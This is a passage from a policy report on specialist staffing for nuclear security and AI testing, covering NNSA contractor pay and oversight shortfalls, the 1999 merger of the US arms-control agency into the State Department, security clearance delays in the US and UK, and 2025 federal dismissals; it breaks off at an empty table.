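NNSA controls the contractors partly through their fees. Before each fiscal year, it works with each contractor on a plan that sets out goals and how NNSA will measure them. At the end of the year, NNSA grades the contractor and decides how much of the available fee to pay. NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), for example, grades the company that runs the Livermore laboratory. Every plan includes an objective on recruiting and keeping staff. A contractor that does this badly could lose part of its fee, though the objective is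 one of many.

The contractors don't use the government's pay grades. Each compares its jobs with similar ones elsewhere, using NNSA-approved salary surveys. A contractor only has to notify NNSA of proposed pay rises that are no higher than the survey's, but it must justify higher ones, for example with evidence that people are leaving or that certain jobs are hard to fill. Contractors also compare their benefits with those of at least 15 similar companies.

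This lets the laboratories follow the market on pay, but not outbid the richest employers. One contractor told GAO that it could match other employers' base salaries but not their bonuses and stock options.

NNSA must also approve unusual or expensive changes to pay and benefits. It received 39 such requests in fiscal 2022 and tried to decide each within 60 days. One contractor said decisions could take three to six months. NNSA did not record how long its reviews took, so it could not show who was right. Part of the disagreement may be about when the 60 days begin, since contractors often discuss a draft with NNSA before submitting the official request. The NNSA branch that handles the requests was short of staff, and a few vacancies there could slow recruitment at laboratories with thousands of employees.

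NNSA has some freedom over the pay of its own staff. Congress lets it fill up to 1,200 scientific, technical and contracting posts outside the ordinary competitive process. The maximum basic salary for these posts was $191,900 in 2024, before any supplement for location. NNSA can also offer payments of up to 25% of basic pay to recruit or keep people, but from 2013 to 2022 it spent only $3.6 million on them, or about $200 per employee per year.

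NNSA competes for staff with its own contractors, among other employers. When a federal engineer leaves for a laboratory, NNSA has one fewer person overseeing the work, but the engineer still works in the nuclear complex. The net effect depends on whether the complex needed people more to do the work or to check it.

### From graduate to specialist

The laboratories have to train many of their own specialists because few other employers teach the same skills. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so new weapons designers have to learn to use computer simulations, smaller experiments and records of old tests to judge whether a warhead will work.

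A typical route for a scientist has four stages, though people with industrial experience may skip the first two.

1. **Internship.** All six contractors that GAO examined use internships or fellowships, and three have worked with nearby universities to recruit students or design relevant courses. One contractor used to give permanent jobs to fewer than 10 interns a year and now takes more than 30. That is still a small part of recruitment at sites this large, where one contractor hired about 1,300 people in fiscal 2022.
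2. **Postdoctoral post.** Many scientists with a new doctorate start with a fixed-term research job, usually for two or three years. They can often work on unclassified subjects, such as materials or computing, and publish the results. This gives the laboratory time to judge their ability, and they can still return to a university if they don't like weapons work.
3. **Clearance.** Anyone who works with weapons design information needs a "Q" clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret, and must be a US citizen.
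4. **Mentored work.** The recruit then works under experienced colleagues until the laboratory considers them qualified. In a design group this could mean analysing one component of an existing warhead before taking responsibility for a larger part.

Verification specialists follow much the same route, but they learn to build and test instruments for inspectors. One hard problem in their field is confirming that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. Solving it requires people who know how warheads work, and almost all of them train at weapons laboratories. Someone who thinks nuclear arsenals are the main danger may still want the laboratories to keep some weapons expertise, because disarmament inspectors would need it.

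Mentoring probably limits how many recruits a laboratory can use. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) describes hiring as strong but warns that new staff take a long time to qualify. Experienced staff have to teach them while keeping weapons programmes on schedule. Some hiring managers therefore prefer experienced candidates, but four of the six contractors told GAO that few such candidates exist for critical jobs above entry level.

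Laboratories also try to keep skills in use by sending staff on temporary assignments to other sites, and NNSA has a Stockpile Responsiveness Program to exercise the skills new weapons would require. It is less clear how many scientists the complex needs. In a 2026 review of NNSA's science and technology plan, GAO recommended that the agency analyse the workforce for this research.

### Hiring and attrition at the sites

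The contractors have been good at filling posts. In the years GAO examined, mostly 2018 to 2022, the six sites that set staffing targets always had at least 93% of the staff they planned for, and most had about 100% in most years. The seventh site sets hiring goals instead, and it exceeded its 2022 goal by 15%. Candidates accepted between 80% and 93% of job offers. Those who declined cited pay, location or slow hiring.

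These totals can hide shortages in particular jobs. Contractors had trouble recruiting scientists, engineers and radiation-monitoring technicians. They also set their own staffing targets and can change them during the year if funding or work changes, so a site that meets its target may still have fewer people than it would like.

Annual attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, ranged from 5.3% to over 12% between 2018 and 2023. It rose in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans quit their jobs. NNSA allowed a pay rise in mid-2022, and attrition fell from over 10% to around 8% the following year. NNSA officials credit their measures for the drop, but attrition also fell in industry and the rest of government, so the pay rise may explain only part of it.

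An attrition rate of 8% is low compared with industry. Professional and business services, the closest category in the labour statistics, lost between 58% and 65% of staff a year in the same period. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the industry figures include seasonal and temporary workers. When one contractor included its own temporary staff, its attrition rate more than doubled, to about 25%.

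Small changes in attrition matter more when training takes longer. The table shows how many people would still be in training if a job took five years to learn. The five-year figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the workforce stays the same size and that new and experienced staff leave at the same rate.

| Annual attrition | Staff still in training | Trained staff per trainee |
|---|---|---|
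| 5.3% | 24% | 3.2 |
| 8% | 34% | 1.9 |
| 12% | 47% | 1.1 |

At 12%, each trained person would have almost one trainee to teach, and a growing site would have even more trainees. A laboratory can meet its staffing target every year in these conditions and still become less capable. Some sites may be losing recruits before they become useful, since GAO found high attrition among people with less than five years' service at the Kansas City plant.

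### Too few people to check the work

NNSA's federal staff need enough expertise to tell when a contractor has made a bad technical decision, though they don't need to be able to design a warhead. Two studies found that the agency had too few federal staff. NNSA carried out the first with the Office of Personnel Management in 2018. Its cost and evaluation office carried out the second in 2020, taking future work into account.

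| Study | Staff needed | Staff at the time | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,928 | 1,608 | 320 |
| 2020 | 2,369 by fiscal 2026 | 1,685 | 684 |

GAO reviewed both studies' methods and considered them sound. The 2020 figure is now probably too low because it did not include the staff NNSA would need to take over the Savannah River Site contract.

The shortage has affected weapons programmes. In 2020 an internal review found that NNSA's programme offices had too few people to evaluate contractors' technical decisions on the B61-12 bomb and an upgrade of the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The lack of staff left some risks unaddressed and contributed to the failure of an important electrical component. The 2020 staffing study also found too few people to oversee construction projects, including a plant at Savannah River for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads.

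More staff would not solve every problem with these projects. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, while delays grew from 9 years to 30. GAO attributes the increases to management problems, vendors and input costs. Better supervision might have caught some of the management problems sooner, but it would not have lowered input costs.

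NNSA repeatedly requested fewer staff than its studies showed it needed, partly because of a legal limit on its federal workforce. The limit was 1,690 from fiscal 2015 until Congress raised it to 1,890 for 2020, and Congress abolished it in 2023. But NNSA requested only 1,753 people for 2020, fewer than the new limit allowed. Officials told GAO that the White House restricts the agency's budget requests and that NNSA could not hire and train everyone it needed in one year. In 2024, NNSA planned to request 2,166 people for fiscal 2026, about 200 fewer than it needed.

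The agency also struggled to grow because so many people left. Between 2013 and 2022 it hired 1,736 people and lost about 1,700. Half of those who left retired, and almost all the rest resigned or moved to another job. Officials in the nonproliferation office said the staff shortage caused some departures by leaving scientists and other technical staff with too much work.

NNSA then had a record year for hiring in 2024 and reached 2,000 federal staff, according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. The newspaper adds that an internal study found the agency needed about 700 more people. If this is the 2020 study, which found a shortfall of 684 when the workforce was smaller, NNSA was only about 370 people short of that study's target in 2024. If it is a newer study, the agency needs about 2,700 people in total.

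NNSA has since lost staff, partly through the dismissals of February 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Williams* (2026) reports that NNSA administrator Brandon Williams told Congress in April 2026 that the agency planned to hire about 100 federal employees to rebuild. Even if NNSA had kept all 2,000 people, hiring another 100 would leave it about 270 below the 2020 study's target.

NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $577 million for federal salaries and expenses, 10% more than in 2026. It also requests $8.8 billion to modernise weapons production, about 12% more than the regular and supplementary funding for 2026 combined. If Congress agrees, the budget for federal supervision will grow slightly more slowly than the budget for modernising production.

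GAO made three recommendations on NNSA's federal staffing in 2024 and has closed two. NNSA introduced a system that shows vacancies across the agency and set up a working group on recruitment and retention. It also built a tool to track how offices respond to the annual staff survey, although the government cancelled the 2025 survey. The third recommendation, still open, is that NNSA measure whether its recruitment and retention efforts work. In February 2026 officials told GAO that they had begun to do so.

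NNSA could also reduce the shortage by supervising contractors less. An internal report in 2022 suggested giving them more authority over operations, which appeals to them because pay approvals are slow. The Energy Department's Office of Science has let laboratory directors approve important stages of 20 construction projects, and NNSA is drafting guidance to limit independent reviews. Officials expect such changes to save time and money, but GAO warns that they could weaken federal oversight, since laboratory directors work for the contractors. Routine decisions on benefits are therefore safer to hand over than technical reviews, where the failed electrical component showed the harm weak supervision can do.

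### The independent arms-control agency

From 1961 to 1999 the United States had a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). It led many negotiations, headed delegations and helped carry out treaties, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats. It was independent so that someone would make the case for arms control directly to the president, even if the State Department or the military disagreed.

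ACDA was declining well before it closed. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, a think-tank study from before the merger, found that other agencies had developed their own expertise. ACDA kept a clear advantage only in areas such as multilateral diplomacy, chemical disarmament and nuclear nonproliferation. Its director had also lost influence, and the agency was losing its place in the chain of command for negotiations.

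The State Department's inspector general had reached a similar view in December 1992 but recommended reviving the agency and giving it more technical work. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* used his findings to argue for closing it instead. Former ambassador Stephen Ledogar recalls that the agency was "under attack and crippled" after Republicans won the 1994 congressional elections, in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016).

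The Clinton administration announced the merger in April 1997. It planned for the State Department to absorb ACDA's staff as well as its functions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*. The merger took effect on 1 April 1999.

ACDA's last director, John Holum, defended the change at a briefing the day before. According to the USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1999), he argued that it might be a product of the agency's success, because arms control had become more central to foreign policy. The law was also meant to preserve ACDA's independent voice. Under the new structure, the State Department's under secretary for arms control would also be a senior adviser to the president, according to remarks published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

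### What the merger gained and lost

The merger moved arms-control specialists into the department that runs foreign policy, but later assessments found few clear benefits. The merger created separate bureaus for arms control, nonproliferation, and verification and compliance. The bureaus' responsibilities were unclear and their workloads uneven, and some arms-control offices had lost much of their work.

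In 2004 the State Department's inspector general examined the bureaus to evaluate the merger. A draft of his report prompted another reorganisation. In 2005, after what the Arms Control Association, an advocacy nonprofit, calls a one-sided internal debate, the department combined its arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus. In 2009 GAO found that the department could not show that this reorganisation had achieved its objectives.

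A Senate hearing in May 2008 examined the results of both changes. The Foreign Service Journal reports that the evidence pointed to a substantial loss of technical and policy expertise and of "historical memory". This memory is useful because negotiators may need to know why their predecessors chose a particular inspection rule decades ago. Foreign Service officers usually change posts every few years, so such knowledge depends heavily on civil servants who stay.

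Holum became less optimistic. In the Arms Control Association's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, written as inspectors prepared to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, he warned that the United States was weakening its ability to design, negotiate and enforce arms-control agreements. His criticism carries some weight because he helped carry out the merger and initially had high hopes for it.

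It is hard to tell how much expertise the government lost because of the merger. ACDA had been losing influence for years, and the administration of George W. Bush wanted fewer negotiated treaties, which gave specialists less to do. ACDA might have lost many of the same people had it stayed independent. The 2005 reorganisation also makes it hard to separate the effects of moving specialists into the State Department from those of later rearranging them there.

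Some duplication may also be worth keeping. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* argues that putting all the expertise in one organization stifles dissent. It cites analysts at the State and Energy Departments who disagreed with other intelligence agencies about important evidence on Iraq's weapons and turned out to be right. A single bureau may need fewer managers, but its specialists have fewer ways to challenge a mistaken view.

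The State Department nevertheless consolidated further in its 2025 reorganisation by merging its two main bureaus in this field into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. The new bureau reports to the under secretary for arms control and international security.

### Borrowed expertise

The bureau has a few hundred officials, too few to include an expert on every kind of missile, reactor and radiation detector, so it borrows specialists. Because the weapons laboratories are federally funded research centres, they can lend staff to government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which the US AI institute can also use. Laboratory scientists also join delegations as technical advisers or answer questions without leaving their jobs. NNSA's nonproliferation budget pays for much of the research on detection and verification, so the State Department can use methods it could not afford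 to develop.

Borrowing experts from the laboratories suits arms control, where the need for them rises and falls with negotiations. A physicist can spend a year advising on a treaty and then return to her laboratory, where her work keeps her skills up to date. Her diplomatic experience may also make her later research more useful. But the State Department still needs a few technical staff of its own who know what to ask the laboratories and can recognise a weak answer. The department also relies on institutions whose main business is nuclear weapons, and their experts may see risks in a proposed limit that an independent scientist would consider minor.

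Britain divides the work in a similar way. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence handle arms-control policy, while AWE, the state-owned company that makes the country's warheads, provides much of the technical expertise. AWE's seismologists help detect foreign nuclear tests. From 2007 its scientists worked with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, on ways for inspectors to confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead without learning its secrets. AWE's staff are public employees but not civil servants, so Britain gets some of the separation of the American model without a private operator.

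NNSA says it has deepened cooperation with Britain in areas including workforce investment under their Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets the two countries share nuclear weapons information.

### Technical staff on the government payroll

The AI institutes keep much more of the technical work inside government than the nuclear field does. The UK institute's researchers are civil servants who test models themselves, and its directors can advise the Prime Minister using their own staff's results, whereas an arms-control official often has to ask a laboratory first. The institute also doesn't need a separate group of officials to judge whether a contractor's tests were sound.

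In return, the institutes have to recruit within government rules on pay and budgets. A contractor that keeps losing engineers can ask NNSA to approve higher pay, but the UK institute can't pay its researchers more than £145,000 unless the government changes the limit. When the US institute stops hiring, part of the country's public testing of AI models stops growing. If NNSA froze its own hiring, the laboratories could still recruit, but fewer federal staff would check their work.

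The contractor model would be hard to copy on a small scale. Annual performance plans, salary surveys and fee reviews make sense for a laboratory with 12,000 people but would be a heavy burden for the US AI institute, which probably has about 33. The government would also need its own experts to judge the contractor's work, and might have to recruit them from the same small group who could do the testing. Many organisations able to evaluate frontier models also work for the companies that build them, so a contractor could have a conflict of interest that the nuclear laboratories mostly avoid because their main customer is the government.

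## Security clearance as a limit on hiring

Nuclear weapons designers cannot do their jobs without a security clearance (official permission to see classified material), but most people who test AI models can do much of their work without one. Clearance usually delays specialists rather than reducing the number a government can hire, and the delay matters most for those who stay only a year or two. Clearance rules also exclude some foreign experts. But several of these employers, including the US AI institute, are limited more by a lack of money for new posts.

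### From sponsorship to access

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own initiative. The American procedure has five steps.

1. **Sponsorship.** A federal agency, or a contractor that does classified work, offers someone a job that needs a clearance and requests an investigation.
2. **Forms.** The candidate gives fingerprints and answers a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and crimes. Mistakes cost time. Investigators rejected 2.9% of cases between April and June 2026, and each took 12.5 days on average to put right, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council oversees vetting across the government.
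3. **Investigation.** The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out 95% of federal investigations. It checks police, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them.
4. **Decision.** Officials called adjudicators judge the findings against government-wide guidelines on matters such as debt and foreign influence. A candidate can appeal against a refusal.
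5. **Access.** The new clearance holder signs a nondisclosure agreement and may then see the classified information that the job requires, but no other secrets. Automated systems keep checking the person's records afterwards, which officials call continuous vetting.

About 80% of the people US agencies vet start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). They start after a preliminary determination, an early decision based on forms, fingerprints and quick record checks, and can do unclassified work while the investigation continues. In spring 2026, the preliminary determination took an average of 24 days for the most sensitive category of posts. The 80% figure is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data.

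In Britain, a recruit first passes the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, right to work, job history and criminal record. If the job needs a clearance, the department asks United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, to investigate and make a recommendation. The most thorough check, Developed Vetting, includes a long interview. *What is developed vetting* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes it as an assessment of the person's whole background, whereas during the Cold War it concentrated on political views.

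### What each level allows

| Level | Who uses it | What the holder may see |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | most US agencies | information whose release could seriously damage national security |
| Top Secret | most US agencies | information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage |
| L | US Energy Department | Secret information in general, but only the least sensitive data on weapons design |
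| Q | US Energy Department | Secret and Top Secret data on weapons design |
| Security Check (SC) | UK government | Secret information, and Top Secret occasionally under supervision |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | UK government | Top Secret information, regularly and unsupervised |

The Energy Department has its own clearance levels, L and Q, because American law puts information about nuclear weapons design and the production of their fuel in a separate category. The investigations for L and Q resemble those for Secret and Top Secret, respectively, but the department decides whether to grant the clearance. Staff who work directly with warheads or weapons-grade material may also need yearly medical and psychological reviews.

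Britain also has a quicker Counter-Terrorist Check, mainly for people who work at sensitive sites or close to public figures.

People who handle select agents, the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, need a security risk assessment. This is separate from a security clearance, which gives access to classified information, and a microbiologist may need either, both or neither. For the assessment, the FBI checks for specific legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or, for people without permanent residence, citizenship of a country the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. Most other foreign scientists can pass. For the highest-risk agents, the laboratory must also judge the person's suitability and keep monitoring it.

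### How long people wait

The most recent figures come from different years and don't all count the same cases.

| Clearance | Time | Period | Cases counted | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Top Secret, whole government | 148 days | January–March 2026 | fastest 90% | 75 days |
| US Secret, whole government | 85 days | January–March 2026 | fastest 90% | 40 days |
| US Top Secret, contractors | 243 days | 2026 | all | — |
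| US Secret, contractors | at least 176 days | 2026 | all | — |
| UK DV, new cases | 98 days on average | November 2022 | all | 85% within 95 days |
| UK SC and Counter-Terrorist Check | 36% within 25 days | November 2022 | all | 85% within 25 days |

American contractors' employees wait longer than the government average, though the table exaggerates the gap because their figure includes the slowest tenth of cases. The fairest comparison is for the last quarter of 2025, when both figures covered the fastest 90% of cases. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs, using DCSA data, reports in *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) that contractors' employees waited 227 days for Top Secret clearance. The government-wide average was 205 days.

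ClearanceJobs reports that investigating a contractor's Top Secret case now takes 97 days and adjudicating it takes 126. Hiring more investigators would therefore speed up only the shorter stage, and cases might then just wait longer for adjudication.

DCSA's backlog fell from 259,000 cases in summer 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, but has since grown. For the following quarter, the Performance Accountability Council reports 121,000 cases, but its supplemental metrics show over 152,000, possibly because one figure is an average and the other a peak.

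The British figures date from a crisis after COVID-19 restrictions ended, when demand for DV rose by 57% in a year. UKSV was short of staff, and its old computer system often failed. In April 2022 it finished only 7% of DV cases within its 95-day target, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Nearly a third of the cases in 2022–23 took more than 180 days. By November 2022 UKSV had 11,700 unfinished DV cases.

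UKSV's performance has improved since then. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), an answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that UKSV had completed its recovery programme in April 2024 and was meeting all its targets. But UKSV regularly reviews its targets with the departments it serves, so they might be easier than those of 2022, and the government refuses to publish detailed performance data, as Jarvis's *Defence* (2026) confirms. The Institute for Government, a think tank, agrees that performance has improved but says that DV can still take over six months.

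### What a wait costs

If a unit hires 40 people a year and each waits nine months for clearance, 30 people are waiting at any time (40 hires a year × 0.75 years). That number would fall to about 16 with the current 148-day average for Top Secret, and to about 8 with the 75-day target.

The long wait delays everyone's classified work, but the unit still gets 40 newly cleared people a year, provided that none of them gives up. If the 30 people waiting are on the payroll at the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress allows for a senior federal specialist, they cost $10.5 million a year, more than Congress gives the US AI institute. How much of that is wasted depends on how much useful unclassified work they can do.

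The share of a job spent waiting for clearance depends on how long the person stays. Someone on a two-year contract who waits eight months, about the current average for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, spends a third of the contract without access. Contractors' employees at the nuclear sites recently left at a rate of about 8% a year, which implies an average stay of about twelve and a half years, and an eight-month wait is about 5% of that.

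Waiting for clearance can remove most of the benefit of a hire. In the earlier invented example, the researcher reduced risk by 6 units during two years in government, while her old employer lost 4 and her later work gained 1, for a net gain of 3. If she can do nothing useful during an eight-month wait, she achieves only 4 units in government and the net gain falls to 1. If half her work is unclassified and she can do that half while she waits, she achieves 5 and the net gain is 2.

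Where she waits also matters. If she stays in her old job until the clearance arrives and then serves the full two years, the field still gains 3 units, but eight months later. The government would probably prefer her to start at once and do whatever unclassified work it has. A candidate who waits elsewhere may also change her mind. The National Audit Office found that more and more people were dropping out of the DV process because they had found other jobs.

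### Which work can start first

Most nuclear weapons work cannot begin without a clearance. One contractor hired about 1,300 people in fiscal 2022. If all of them needed Q clearances and waited 243 days, roughly 870 would be waiting at any time. The real number is probably lower because some jobs need only an L clearance or none, though the Energy Department may clear people faster or slower than defence contractors are cleared. Even so, a laboratory can meet its staffing target while hundreds of its employees cannot do the work they were hired for. New scientists can do useful unclassified research while they wait.

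Arms-control officials also need clearances, because they use secret intelligence to judge whether other countries are complying with treaties. Borrowing laboratory scientists who already have clearances can avoid most of the delay. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the Defense Department takes up to two days to approve a move by someone whom another part of the department has already vetted. Moves between departments may take longer.

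In biodefence, whether someone needs a clearance depends on the post. A scientist who assesses intelligence about foreign biological weapons needs one, but a nurse on a disaster medical team normally doesn't. Someone who manages a contract for an influenza vaccine may need only the ordinary background check for federal employees. A scientist who works with anthrax in unclassified vaccine research needs the FBI's risk assessment but not necessarily a clearance.

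Much AI testing is unclassified, including the evaluations that the US institute leads. For example, an evaluator can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests without seeing classified information. It is harder to tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, and the people best able to judge may need classified knowledge. Recruits waiting for clearance may therefore have to postpone the kind of work that the British government, when it set up its institute, argued only a government can do.

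The UK's AI Security Institute can probably let some researchers start before their clearance arrives. One of its advertisements, for a research lead, requires Security Check clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, but it requires only the baseline check before appointment.

### Citizenship and residence

The US AI institute employs only American citizens. American clearances generally require citizenship too, although agencies can occasionally give a foreign expert limited access. A citizenship rule for all staff would add little to the clearance requirement at a weapons laboratory, but at the AI institute it also excludes foreign researchers from unclassified work they could otherwise start within weeks.

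The UK institute may employ people of any nationality. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is a 25-year-old American, according to the New York Times feature in The Star and The Indian Express. A British researcher with the same skills would have to become an American citizen to take an equivalent job at the US institute.

In Britain, a more common obstacle is not having lived there long enough. According to the AI Security Institute advertisement, SC requires at least two years of UK residence. Many departments have traditionally expected five years for SC and ten for DV, with some room for exceptions. This is partly because UKSV can check British records far more easily than foreign ones. A researcher who moved from California for a two-year post would qualify for SC only as the post ended, unless the institute made an exception.

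Peter Wallich, the former adviser at the institute, told GovInsider that slow and restrictive clearance can keep experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. Such an expert could test a model and publish the results but be unable to attend the meeting where intelligence officials discuss what the results mean. This loss doesn't appear in headcounts, which include the expert as a full member of the technical staff.

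### Is clearance the main bottleneck?

Clearance is the main bottleneck only if faster clearance alone would put more specialists to work than higher pay, faster hiring or more posts would.

Faster vetting clearly wouldn't increase hiring at the US AI institute. None of its teams was hiring in autumn 2026, probably because of its small budget. Faster vetting also wouldn't help ASPR, the US emergency preparedness agency, fill its 1,006 vacancies for disaster responders, because the agency has stopped hiring for them to save money.

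Ordinary hiring procedures can take as long as a security investigation. When ASPR relied on the health department's hiring office, an appointment took 170 days on average, and this was later cut to 106. DCSA's investigations for the most sensitive posts averaged 82 days across all cases in spring 2026. The two periods may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total wait, but an agency that reformed only its vetting could still lose good candidates because its personnel office was slow.

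Pay is probably a bigger obstacle than vetting to hiring senior AI researchers in Britain, where their pay is capped at £145,000. The institute grew quickly despite the vetting rules, but its leaders still treat pay as a top priority. Pay limits also helped to slow vetting itself. In 2022 UKSV was short of 68 digital specialists, which it blamed on the terms it could offer, and without these specialists it struggled to replace its failing computer system.

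Clearance is a more serious limit for people who want to move within government. The Institute for Government reports that long vetting is often the biggest cause of delay when British civil servants change departments. Clearance also matters at American weapons laboratories, which have filled most of their posts but can't use recruits fully until they are cleared. Slow hiring discouraged some of their candidates, though nobody has reported how much of the delay was due to vetting.

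It is also unknown how many specialists vetting deters. The Performance Accountability Council says "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work rather than go through vetting, but doesn't give a number. When an MP asked how vetting delays had affected recruitment, the minister replied only that UKSV was meeting its targets (Jarvis, *Government Departments*, 2025). The National Audit Office chose not to cover the effect on departments' work in its investigation.

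### What vetting protects

The argument for vetting is that one untrustworthy specialist can do more harm than many good ones can prevent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos in the 1940s, gave the Soviet Union details of the first atomic bombs. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before trial, and a scientific panel later found that laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

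Fuchs and Ivins had both passed official checks, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on vetting. British security officials cleared Fuchs despite reports that he was a communist. Ivins had worked at the army institute for about two decades before the 2001 anthrax attacks, so a single check at the start of his career would have revealed little about his state of mind by then. Continuous vetting may work better against people who change, though most of its information comes from records of things like arrests and debts.

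Vetting also creates risks. In 2015 hackers breached the US government's personnel systems and compromised sensitive information, including vetting files, on more than 22 million people, according to *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026). Vetting files describe debts, relationships and past mistakes that a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail.

The acceptable delay therefore depends on what the person will see. In the example of 40 hires, the employer loses up to 30 person-years of classified work each year while new staff wait for clearance. Preventing one leak of warhead designs could easily justify that loss, but the same wait would be harder to justify for staff who see only test results that the institute intends to publish.

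Governments can also weaken vetting by treating it as a formality. Britain's former prime minister Keir Starmer announced Peter Mandelson, a former minister, as ambassador to Washington before UK Security Vetting (UKSV) had vetted him. Starmer told MPs that UKSV began on 23 December 2024, interviewed Mandelson twice, and recommended on 28 January 2025 that the Foreign Office refuse him Developed Vetting (DV) clearance (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Foreign Office granted it anyway. The check took 36 days, so waiting for the result would have delayed the announcement only a little.

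Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that officials had seemed to look for reasons to avoid vetting him. It wants the government to make no public appointment until the person has the right clearance. If departments applied this rule to ordinary specialists too, recruits would stay in their old jobs until they were cleared, and more of them might drop out.

In April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV, then extended the suspension to all departments until Sir Adrian Fulford completes a review of the vetting system, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers. Until then, a department that badly needs a rare expert cannot accept a risk that UKSV advises against. It is unclear how many people this affects. When an MP asked how many appointments in the past five years had gone against UKSV's advice, the answer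 in Jarvis's *Public Appointments* (2026) gave no number.

### What the reforms achieved

The United States began its current vetting reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018. The fastest 90% of Top Secret clearances took an average of 127 days in late 2022, 220 in the summer of 2025 and 148 in early 2026. Despite the recent improvement, the process is still slower than it was in 2022 and takes about twice as long as the government's target.

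Most of the recent improvement appears to come from faster investigations. Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, the total time fell by 72 days, while DCSA's investigations for the most sensitive posts became 67 days shorter. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Czyz reports that GAO reviewed fiscal 2024 timeliness data and found more than 60% of it inaccurate or incomplete.

The new computer system has been less successful. The Defense Department expected to finish it in 2019 and now aims for the end of fiscal 2027. By 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The whole reform was due to end in fiscal 2026 but will now continue until at least 2028.

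Britain also struggled to replace its vetting technology. A £19 million project ran £9 million over budget, and the Cabinet Office wrote off £2.5 million of the spending. UKSV made faster progress by putting new applicants first. From July 2022, it postponed most DV renewals by a year. The average time for a new DV case fell from 177 days in April 2022 to 98 in November, so recruits could start classified work sooner. The average for renewals rose from 190 days to 255, and people who already had access went longer without a full review.

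Under the American reforms, continuous vetting lets the government learn sooner when a cleared employee gets into trouble, but following up the alerts adds to the backlog that new recruits have to wait behind. Continuous vetting produced about 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal 2023 and more than 100,000 by mid-2025. Some alerts require a new investigation, and in spring 2026 the number of these cases waiting at DCSA tripled, from 9,000 to 27,000.

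## How governments lose specialists through dismissals, shutdowns and reorganisation

A US agency can take more than a year to hire, clear and train a specialist, but it can dismiss a recent recruit in a day. In 2025 the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce reached employers in nuclear security, biodefence and AI. The dismissals that got most attention, at the nuclear weapons agency and at NIST, were small or short-lived. Many more people resigned. The most lasting loss of expertise was probably at the State Department, which closed whole arms-control teams.

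### How an agency sheds staff

New federal employees spend their first year or two on probation, with few legal protections. According to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), an executive order of April 2025 let agencies weigh their own needs as well as employees' performance when deciding whether to keep them. Agencies no longer have to explain what a dismissed employee did badly. The Office of Personnel Management is writing new rules on appeals and says that these employees have no right to appeal until the rules are final.

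A government that wants to cut jobs quickly therefore tends to start with its newest staff, whatever their skills. Agencies that have recently been recruiting can lose the most people this way. NNSA had a record year for hiring in 2024, and the following January about 300 of its roughly 2,000 federal staff were on probation. Some of them were long-serving employees, because promotion to a management post can start a new probation. The waste is greatest in classified work, where someone who spends the first eight months waiting for a clearance and loses the job after a year has done only four months of the work they were hired for.

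A reduction in force, the formal name for a layoff, is slower. The agency abolishes posts and ranks civil servants in similar jobs by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. The lowest-ranked leave first, which should keep long-serving experts fairly safe, but staff are ranked only against others in the same "competitive area", which the agency defines. If the agency defines the area as a single office and closes that office, seniority does not protect the staff there.

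The deferred resignation programme of early 2025 let employees resign and keep their pay and benefits until the end of September. About 75,000 people reportedly accepted, according to the American Institute of Physics. The offer probably appealed most to people who were close to retirement or could easily find other work, as many specialists can.

When Congress has not passed a budget, agencies furlough staff whose work they consider non-essential, sending them home until funding resumes. An agency can lose staff in a reorganisation without laying anyone off, because people whose office is about to move or close may look for another job.

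GAO's figures for 2025 cover whole departments, so they include NNSA under Energy and NIST under Commerce.

| Department or agency | Share of all staff who left | Share of probationary staff who left | Staff on probation, end of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
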